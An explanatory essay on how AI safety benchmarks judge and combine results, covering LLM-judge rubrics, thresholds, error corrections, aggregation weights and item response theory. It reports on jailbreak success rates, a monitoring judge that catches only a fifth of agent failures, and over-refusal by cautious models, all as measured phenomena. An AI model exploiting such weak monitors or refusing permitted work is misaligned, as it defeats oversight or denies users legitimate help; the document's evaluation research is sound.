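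A benchmark that adopts local standards also has no basis for criticising a local rule. Pluralis counts encouraging an illegal act as unsafe, so its labels depend on what each government has banned. This seems harmless for e-cigarettes, which are illegal to import or use in Singapore. But in a country that bans criticism of its leaders, a model could be marked down under the same definition for helping somebody write an accurate critical article, much as China's standard penalises harm to the national image. Builders could limit the damage by splitting the safety label again, to separate acts that are harmful in themselves from acts that are risky mainly because they are illegal. Eating datura seeds, which feature in the Indian and Bangladeshi prompts, is poisonous in any country, whereas packing an e-cigarette is dangerous mainly where the law forbids it.

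## Choosing how a response is judged harmful

The judge that labels most of a benchmark's responses scores text against a written definition of harm, called a rubric. A threshold then turns the score into the label "harmful" or "harmless". The benchmark's builders choose the text the judge reads, the wording of the rubric and the threshold.

### What the judge reads

Whether a reply seems harmful can depend on the question. "A locksmith can drill the lock out" is ordinary household advice, but not if the user has just asked how to get into their boss's filing cabinet. Some researchers nevertheless show the judge only the reply. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used this method and lists as a limitation that the resulting labels can't establish whether a reply is correct when that depends on the request.

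Builders who do show the judge the request may have two versions to choose from, because testers often disguise a harmful request before giving it to a model. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on such tests, measured how much the choice matters. They took 397 saved replies to disguised requests from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave each to HarmBench's own judge twice, once with the original request and once with the disguised one. The judge called 83% to 94% of the replies harmful when it saw the disguised request, depending on which AI model had helped write the disguise, and 3% to 18% of the same replies harmful when it saw the original. The gap was 71 to 87 percentage points.

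Neither set of verdicts is obviously right. Hong and colleagues suggest that giving the judge the disguised request may make a harmless reply look harmful, and that giving it the original may cause it to miss a harmful reply to the altered question. Another judge, given only the replies, classified 27% to 61% of them as harmful. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so we don't know which figure is closest to the truth. This is also an extreme case, with one tested model and one kind of disguise. Still, to interpret an "attack success rate" of 90%, a reader would need to know which request the judge was given.

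### Whether the judge follows the rubric

An LLM judge may not apply a benchmark builder's definition of harm, however carefully it is written. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, some of them general language models and others specialised for safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned in training.

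The rubric is usually the only statement of the benchmark builders' values, but the judge may not follow it. If the rubric classifies the locksmith advice as harmless and the judge flags it anyway, an auditor who only reads the rubric will miss the error. The auditor can test for this by reversing that line of the rubric and running the judge again. If the labels barely change, the judge wasn't using the line.

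Judges also apply a rubric unevenly. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also gave inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same reply.

### Turning two costs into a threshold

Suppose a judge reports a probability *p* that a reply is harmful. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, which labels a harmless reply harmful, and *M* the loss from a miss, which labels a harmful reply harmless.

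If the judge says "harmful", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it says "harmless", the expected cost is *pM*. "Harmful" is the cheaper label when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

and rearranging this gives the threshold above which the judge should say "harmful":

*p*\* = *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the judge should flag any reply with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The threshold depends only on this ratio. This is an example of inductive risk, because the threshold encodes somebody's view of how bad each mistake would be.

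Doctors also use this arithmetic in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He evidently considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An auditor can do the same with a judge's threshold if the judge's scores are accurate probabilities.

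Which judge is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Imagine 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful. Judge A catches 90 of the harmful replies and raises 180 false alarms, while Judge B catches 60 and raises 20. Doctors compare tests by "net benefit", which is true positives minus weighted false positives, divided by the number of cases. The weight is *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*), which is 1/9 at a threshold of 0.1. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices* explains that, for cancer referrals, this threshold means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. Before dividing by 1,000, A scores 90 − 20 = 70 and B scores about 58. If both mistakes are equally bad, the weight is 1, so A scores 90 − 180 = −90 and B scores 40. The ovarian study recommends testing a range of thresholds because doctors disagree about the right one, and benchmark builders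 could do the same.

A threshold that suits a safety filter can give a poor estimate of the harmful-response rate. If 100 replies each have a 20% chance of being harmful, about 20 of them will be harmful, but a threshold of 0.1 labels all 100 harmful and a threshold of 0.5 labels none. Builders who only want the rate could average the probabilities and report 20%. This resembles Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities, and Douglas's objection to that proposal still applies.

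Many judges give a rating instead of a probability, so builders have to find a threshold by other means. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests AI assistants that see the world from the user's viewpoint. Its judge rates each query-response pair, and a rating at or above the threshold means the assistant understood the danger. The researchers compared the judge's results at different thresholds with the majority vote of three annotators on 225 pairs. They chose 3 because it had the highest balanced accuracy, 89.4%, though 4 did about as well.

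Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases that the judge gets right and the share of negative cases that it gets right, so the two groups count equally however many cases each contains. The annotators labelled about 149 pairs (66.2%) "understood" and about 76 "not understood", so one mistake among the 76 lowers the score about as much as two among the 149. Wrongly crediting an assistant with understanding therefore counts as about twice as bad as wrongly denying it. Many people would endorse that ratio for a safety test, but it comes from the mix of cases in the sample and would change with a different mix.

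### Twelve wordings of one definition

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied the judge's instructions but kept the replies, the judge and the definition of harm fixed. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under 12 prompts. All 12 prompts define a harmful reply as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

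The prompts differ in two planned ways. Half tell the judge to split a reply into separate claims and check each one, and half ask for a single overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts cast the judge as an experienced safety expert and others give it no role. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Largest change from rewording alone (points) |
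|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

DeepSeek V3's rate nearly tripled between the most lenient prompt and the strictest, and most of that difference came from rewording alone. The rate was 17.8% under a prompt that opens with "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and 35.1% under one that opens with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", a gap that few people would predict from the wording.

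Changing the judge's prompt affected the models' rankings less than their harmful-response rates. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two prompts typically disagreed about roughly one pair. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt. GLM-5 had a higher harmful-response rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, a lower rate under two, and the same rate under one. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's first place as stable, but when Zhang resampled the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the prompt in about half of the samples. The prompt's wording could therefore affect a buyer's choice between GLM-5 and Sonnet, but not between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1.

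The harmful-response rate varied most across the prompts for copyright items, such as requests for protected text, where it changed by 39.6 points. It varied by 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, by 4.3 for chemical and biological items, and not at all for harassment. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of about 12 points. Copyright items account for about 10 of those points because they make up a quarter of the requests.

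The shared definition probably fits copyright badly. A model that recites a song's lyrics may have infringed copyright, but it hasn't given anyone information that *enables* an infringement, so the judge has to guess what the definition requires. If so, builders could remove much of the instability by specifying how much protected text counts as harmful. Zhang's headline figure is therefore weak evidence that wording matters as much for weapons or hacking.

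### What a multiverse analysis can settle

Zhang's experiment is a small multiverse analysis, in which researchers rerun an analysis under every defensible combination of choices to see how much the result changes. Social scientists run larger ones. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran one study under 960 combinations of decisions, including the machine learning method and the statistical test. In AI safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists 29 kinds of choice that could affect its results, six of them about scoring. It covers 18 combinations in its main analysis and 384 in an exploratory one. Even two options for each of the 29 would give more than 500 million combinations.

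Nobody can run every combination, so researchers select some, and they could widen the spread of results by including unreasonable options or narrow it by leaving out inconvenient ones. The share of combinations that agree on a result also isn't the probability that the result is right. GLM-5 ranked behind Sonnet under nine of twelve prompts, but this doesn't make it 75% likely that GLM-5 is the less safe model, because all twelve prompts could share a fault.

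Zhang says the experiment shows that the prompts lead to different results, but not which prompt is right. Still, 13.3% and 37.5% can't both be the share of DeepSeek V3's replies that meet one precise definition. Either at least one prompt leads the judge to misapply the definition, or the definition is loose enough to allow both results, and choosing the wording involves an implicit value choice. Zhang favours the second explanation and calls such benchmarks "under-specified". Labelling the disputed replies by hand could show which explanation is correct, but Zhang leaves that for later work.

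Sonnet judged its own replies as well as the other models', so its row in the table deserves extra caution. When Zhang tried three different judge models, the average rank agreement fell to 0.74. But one of them, GLM-5, received all the prompts with the third wording, which was also the strictest for most models when Sonnet was the judge. We can't tell how much of the fall came from changing the judge and how much from the wording.

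Benchmark builders can depend less on one wording of the judge's prompt by using several. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* had its judge label each reply under three equivalent prompts and then resolved the disagreements. Agreement between the prompts averaged 0.747 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This method doesn't protect against a bias that all three prompts share.

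### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supplies the hand labels that Zhang's experiment lacks, though for different replies and judges. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four models, both plainly and in adversarial forms. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies from 0 to 1, and people then labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers wrote 2,370 of the 6,642 labels. Labellers they hired, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, wrote the rest.

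The labels run from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the audit counts 3 or more as harmful. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 replies in the sample as harmful, but by the audit's standard only 1,437 (22%) were, and the other 78% were false positives.

The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. On average the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's judge correctly judged about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the judges' scores didn't reliably rank harmful replies above harmless ones. On Llama's replies, JailJudge, another of the four, gave a harmful reply a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the form of the request.

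These judges are probably better in ordinary use than "coin flip" suggests. StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated every harmless reply in the test as harmful, so the test left out most easy cases, such as flat refusals. The four judges are also fairly old, and one builds on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Newer judges have done well on less selective samples. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one human annotator labelled 185 replies for unsafe compliance and agreed with a kappa of 0.86, though this measures agreement with only one person.

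Some of the judges' "mistakes" reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may also come from different definitions of harm. Its labellers scored whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful. A judge that follows Zhang's definition, which requires usable information, would mark such replies as not harmful and be counted as wrong, even though it worked as intended.

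Evaluators often count a request as a successful attack if the judge flags *any* of many replies to it. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, then 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The audit's researchers also recalculated attack success rates of the kind found in published work, multiplying each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the adversarial method with the highest success rate before this correction had the lowest afterwards.

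This correction can only lower a rate, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful replies that the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 replies and its precision is 22%. The corrected rate is 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%. If 5% of the 700 unflagged replies were also harmful, another 35 would bring the true rate to 10.1%. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit can't be used to estimate how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

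Taking a majority vote among judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by the human labels, as one would expect if they had learned similar habits. The researchers therefore offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Accuracy on new replies may be lower, because the researchers picked those requests using the same labels. More importantly, dropping requests that are hard to judge changes what the benchmark measures, and subtle harms will tend to disappear from it.

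### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Epidemiologists have long had a fuller correction, because medical tests make the same two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it labels harmful) and its specificity (the share of harmless replies it labels harmless). Evaluators estimate both by having people label a sample of replies, called a calibration set.

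The replies that a judge flags are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it gets wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 calls 30% of a model's replies harmful, the true rate is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Of 1,000 replies, about 143 are harmful, and the judge flags 129 of them. It also flags 171 of the 857 harmless replies, for a total of 300. More than half of the replies it flags are harmless, because harmless replies are so much more common than harmful ones.

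The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. With 1,000 test replies, the raw 30% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If evaluators estimated sensitivity from 100 hand-labelled harmful replies and specificity from 100 harmless ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 24% for the true rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more harmless replies is especially useful when harm is rare.

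A very low observed rate can be especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate unless people have checked independently. For example, if a judge catches a fifth of harmful replies and never raises false alarms, an observed rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%.

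### When the judge treats two models differently

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every model if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is truly harmful. Reusing them fails if the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the reply, for instance because one model's long warnings lead the judge to misclassify its replies.

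Suppose Models A and B both have a true harmful-response rate of 14.3%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A's replies and 0.95 for B's. It will report 30% for A and about 17% for B, a gap of 13 points between two equally safe models. If evaluators correct both rates with A's figures, they get 14% for A and −4% for B. The correction widens the false gap to 18 points because it divides the gap by 0.7. The impossible negative rate can alert evaluators to the error, but those who round it up to zero will conclude that B never gives harmful responses.

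Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which two judges reversed the ranking of two models on a knowledge test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A shared correction widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

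Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With one judge, the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model. If that number is low, or differs much between the models, they should weaken their claims.

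The danger probably applies to safety judges too, although Fiedler didn't test them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge differed by 13 points between two models' replies to the same kind of request. The judge's sensitivity, specificity or both must have differed too.

### Whose labels calibrate the judge

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that people either agree or resolve their disagreements through a protocol fixed in advance. That is a large assumption for safety, because in DICES-350 the company's experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on about a third of the conversations.

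Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe how well a judge matches a particular group of raters. Suppose the raters who gave the judge a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 were fairly lenient. A stricter group labels the same replies, agrees with more of the judge's harmful labels and finds more harmful replies that the judge missed. Measured against this group, the judge might have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Correcting the observed 30% with these values gives (0.3 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25/0.75, or 33%, instead of 14%. Both calculations are correct, because each estimates the share of replies that its own group of raters would call harmful.

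## Combining results into one safety score

A benchmark that covers several kinds of harm measures a model's rate of harmful responses for each kind. Its builders usually combine these rates into one score, so they have to decide how much weight to give each harm. Suppose two models answer prompts about weapons, burglary and harassment, and evaluators combine the results using three different sets of weights.

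| | Model A's harmful-response rate | Model B's harmful-response rate | Equal weights | Weights by severity | Weights by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2% | 6% | 33.3% | 80% | 1% |
| Burglary | 10% | 12% | 33.3% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 30% | 15% | 33.3% | 5% | 90% |
| Model A combined | | | 14.0% | 4.6% | 27.9% |
| Model B combined | | | 11.0% | 7.4% | 14.6% |

To get a combined rate, the evaluators multiply each of a model's rates by its weight and add the results. Model B ranks as safer if they weight the three harms equally or by how often users ask about each, but Model A ranks as safer if they weight them by how bad each harm would be.

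An evaluator could combine severity and prevalence by multiplying how often people ask about each harm, how often the model responds harmfully and how bad one such response is. The severity weights treat a harmful response about burglary as three times as bad as one about harassment. With that ratio, Model A does less total harm only if a harmful response about weapons is more than 324 times as bad as one about harassment. The severity weights make it only 16 times as bad. Someone thinking of a nerve agent attack might say a million, and someone who doubts anybody could act on the answer might say ten. Evidence about past attacks could narrow that range, but it can't show how many insults are as bad as a death.

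Builders who report the share of all prompts that a model fails also weight each harm by the number of prompts they wrote for it. In the HarmBench data analysed in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 100 of the 398 items concern copyright and 56 concern chemical and biological harm. A model that fails every copyright item loses 25 percentage points, while one that fails every chemical and biological item loses 14, a weighting few people would choose deliberately.

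### Grading severity

Most benchmarks don't grade harms by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The builders of the other 22 relied on their own judgement, had a language model assign the grades, or gave no reason.

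Even a well-founded set of grades only ranks harms, so someone still has to decide how much worse each grade is than the one below it. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers' mental health, using a four-level scale from clinical practice. Experts converted levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one failure at the top level counts as much as ten at level 1. If the levels were evenly spaced, it would count as much as three. A model with one top-level failure is therefore worse than a model with five level-1 failures under the experts' severities (1 against 0.5), but better under even spacing (1 against 1.67).

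Converting harm into money leaves the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues give an illustrative estimate of what copyright violations might cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items under jailbreaks (0.6%) by the share of relevant queries (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.65 million) and a typical damages award ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year. Awards vary so much that the estimate falls to about $150 if the award is two standard deviations below the typical one, on a logarithmic scale, and rises to about $1.3 million if it is two above. The assumption about damages therefore affects the estimate far more than doubling the failure rate to 1.2% would.

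### Weighting by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues also propose a way to take prevalence into account:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm prompts, and self-harm accounts for 0.05% of real queries. The calibrated frequency is 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one self-harm request that the model doesn't refuse in every 90,000 queries.

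Two rows of their main table contain a mistake, which the latest version of the paper still has.

| Category, as printed | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

The table has the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence in each other's rows. Swapping the two prevalences would also make the rows consistent, but the paper's appendix shows that the prevalences are right. With the rows corrected, Haiku refused 80.6% of prompts for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence, and its calibrated frequency is 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. The main text repeats the mistake by giving violence the higher frequency. This is an error rather than a value choice, and it doesn't affect the paper's general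 point that similar refusal rates can go with very different exposure.

Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but it isn't necessarily true of a total across categories. Their appendix contains a counterexample. Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of prompts on average across the four categories and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, so Opus ranks as safer when the categories have equal weights. Weighting the categories by prevalence reverses the order. Opus would fail to refuse about 20 harmful requests per 1,000 queries and Llama about 14, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content (68.8% against 80.2%), which make up 86% of the real queries in the four categories.

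To conclude that Llama was safer, we would need to know whether those replies hurt anyone. The formula counts every reply that isn't a refusal, including vague ones and perhaps a love scene for an adult's novel. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical and that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a common nuisance.

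Prevalence can also bring facts unrelated to a model's behaviour into its score. In the mental health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases about suicide attempts that caused injury. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as great, because they assume that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%. If we divide by audience size, GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm per conversation is roughly 30% lower than Claude Sonnet 5's, since the estimate also reflects how far each response fell short. A health ministry deciding which company to talk to first would want the total, while a school choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

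### Does one tendency explain the scores?

Weights can change a ranking only because some models do well on one harm and badly on another. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests determined every result, models with a stronger tendency would do better in every category, and any set of weights would produce the same ranking. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests whether a single tendency explains the results, using data from HELM Safety, a leaderboard on which Stanford researchers average the results of five datasets.

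Four of the five datasets seem to test harmful refusal, although HELM Safety's developers don't use that term. Three of these four have average pass rates between 92% and 94%. They are saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every item. They therefore add about the same amount to every model's average and have little influence on the ranking, whatever their official weight. HarmBench, the fourth, has a pass rate of 67%, so the researchers could examine it item by item.

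They had results for 81 models on 398 items. Suppose a model passes most direct requests but fails most requests hidden inside a long story. The stories may test a different tendency, or they may test the same one and just be harder. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, helps to tell these explanations apart by estimating the properties of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

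*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, meaning how strongly it tends to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance rises with ability. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 27% of the time. For a second item with the same difficulty but an *a* of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so it separates the two models much better.

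In a multidimensional version, each model has several abilities. The researchers prefer a version with three abilities, one for each type of HarmBench item: 199 standard items (direct requests), 99 contextual items (requests within a longer scenario) and 100 copyright items.

To compare the versions, they hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the version gave to the actual result. Lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every item would score about 0.63. The best version with one ability scored 0.322, and the version with three scored 0.258, which means the typical probability given to the actual result (a geometric mean) rose from 72% to 77%. The three-ability version scored best in all five random splits of the data.

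The best one-ability version, which scored 0.322, has an extra number for each item, the minimum chance of passing that even the weakest model has. Without that number, the formula above scored 0.470 with one ability, worse than the 0.330 scored by a simpler version that gives all items the same discrimination. The fair comparison for the three-ability score of 0.258 is therefore 0.322, since comparing it with 0.470 would greatly exaggerate the case for three abilities.

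Copyright items account for much of the difference. A model's ability on standard items correlated at 0.785 with its ability on contextual items, but only at 0.451 with its ability on copyright items. The researchers suggest that whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the words in training, which has little to do with recognising harm. (Copyright was also where rewording the judge's instructions changed results most in Zhang's experiment.) When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.278 and 0.293. A better one-ability formula might have narrowed it further, because this test used the one that had done worst on the full data, chosen for a cleaner comparison. There is therefore strong evidence against averaging copyright items with the others, but weaker evidence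 for dividing the rest.

A mixed score can still be useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that needn't rise and fall together. But a builder who defends a safety score this way has to justify its weights by the score's purpose.

### Comparing developers on the same item

If HarmBench measured only refusal of harmful requests, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Psychometricians check tests for this by looking for *differential item functioning*, which means that groups matched on the attribute being measured have different chances of passing the same item. They developed the method for testing people, for example to find exam questions that are harder for girls than for boys of the same ability.

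The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They first estimated each model's refusal ability from all 398 items and sorted the models into three bands by ability. Then, for each item, they counted passes and failures within each band. An item might have these invented counts:

| Ability band | OpenAI models: pass, fail | Anthropic models: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6, 2 | 1, 3 |
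| Middle | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |
| High | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |

In the low band, the odds of passing are 6 to 2 for OpenAI's models and 1 to 3 for Anthropic's, so OpenAI's odds are 9 times as high. In the middle band they are 7 times as high. The high band gives no information, because every model passes. A formula called the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands. In each band, one multiplies OpenAI's passes by Anthropic's failures and divides by the number of models, then adds up the bands. One does the same with OpenAI's failures and Anthropic's passes, and divides the first sum by the second:

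(6×3/12 + 7×2/12) / (2×1/12 + 1×2/12) = 8

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the developers at equal ability. But with so few models and as many as 398 items, some large ratios can arise by chance. To account for this, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged an item in the real results only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those simulated extremes.

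By this strict standard, 13 items behaved differently for the two developers. When the researchers repeated the procedure within each type of item, matching models on their ability with standard, contextual or copyright items alone, only one item still did. One explanation is that the single score had matched models with different strengths. If one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing direct ones, two of their models can have the same total and still differ on many individual items.

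This doesn't prove that the developer difference is spurious. If Anthropic's models really were more reluctant to reproduce protected text, matching models on their copyright ability would remove that difference. The procedure can find an item that differs from others of its type, but not a difference shared by the whole type. A strict cut-off applied to only 32 models will also miss many real differences. With a looser cut-off, which each item should exceed 5% of the time by chance, about 20 items would be flagged by chance alone. The researchers flagged 94 when they matched on the single score and 50 when they matched within types. When they grouped items by the seven harms that HarmBench covers, two cybercrime items still exceeded the strict cut-off.

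The looser counts may also be too high because models from one developer share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less information than 21 unrelated ones. The 81 models are those on the leaderboard with complete results, and a different set could give different abilities and flags.

The results also depend on the judges, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) that graded the replies. The researchers counted an item as passed only if both models gave it a perfect grade, so a flagged item may reflect how the judges grade one developer's style of refusal. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own judge, so their results apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety scores it.

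### Averaging whole benchmarks

The same problems arise when evaluators average entire benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that ranks leading models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Such an average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several of the tests measure.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such overlaps in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated 134 models' abilities on each benchmark separately and analysed how the abilities varied together. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but caution that these names only summarise the pattern. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were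 almost unrelated (correlation 0.01), so a buyer can infer almost nothing about how truthful a model is from how readily it refuses.

Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusal (correlation 0.89), but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. Five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests, and only one is meant to test over-refusal. If a more cautious version of a model gained 10 points on each of the five, lost 40 on the over-refusal benchmark and scored the same on the other two, its average would still rise by 1.25 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score.

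Benchmarks that share a label don't reliably measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative. A shared scoring method (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did. An evaluator who averages ten judge-scored benchmarks may therefore give a lot of weight to whatever such judges tend to reward.

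### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised the possibility that many safety scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results that varies most across the models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated this score with the models' ranks on safety benchmarks, with each benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

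| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

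Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore raise its score on one of these by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". More capable models tended to score worse on benchmarks for jailbreaks, sycophancy and knowledge of weapons, but better on ETHICS, so an average of them all would mix scores that move in opposite directions.

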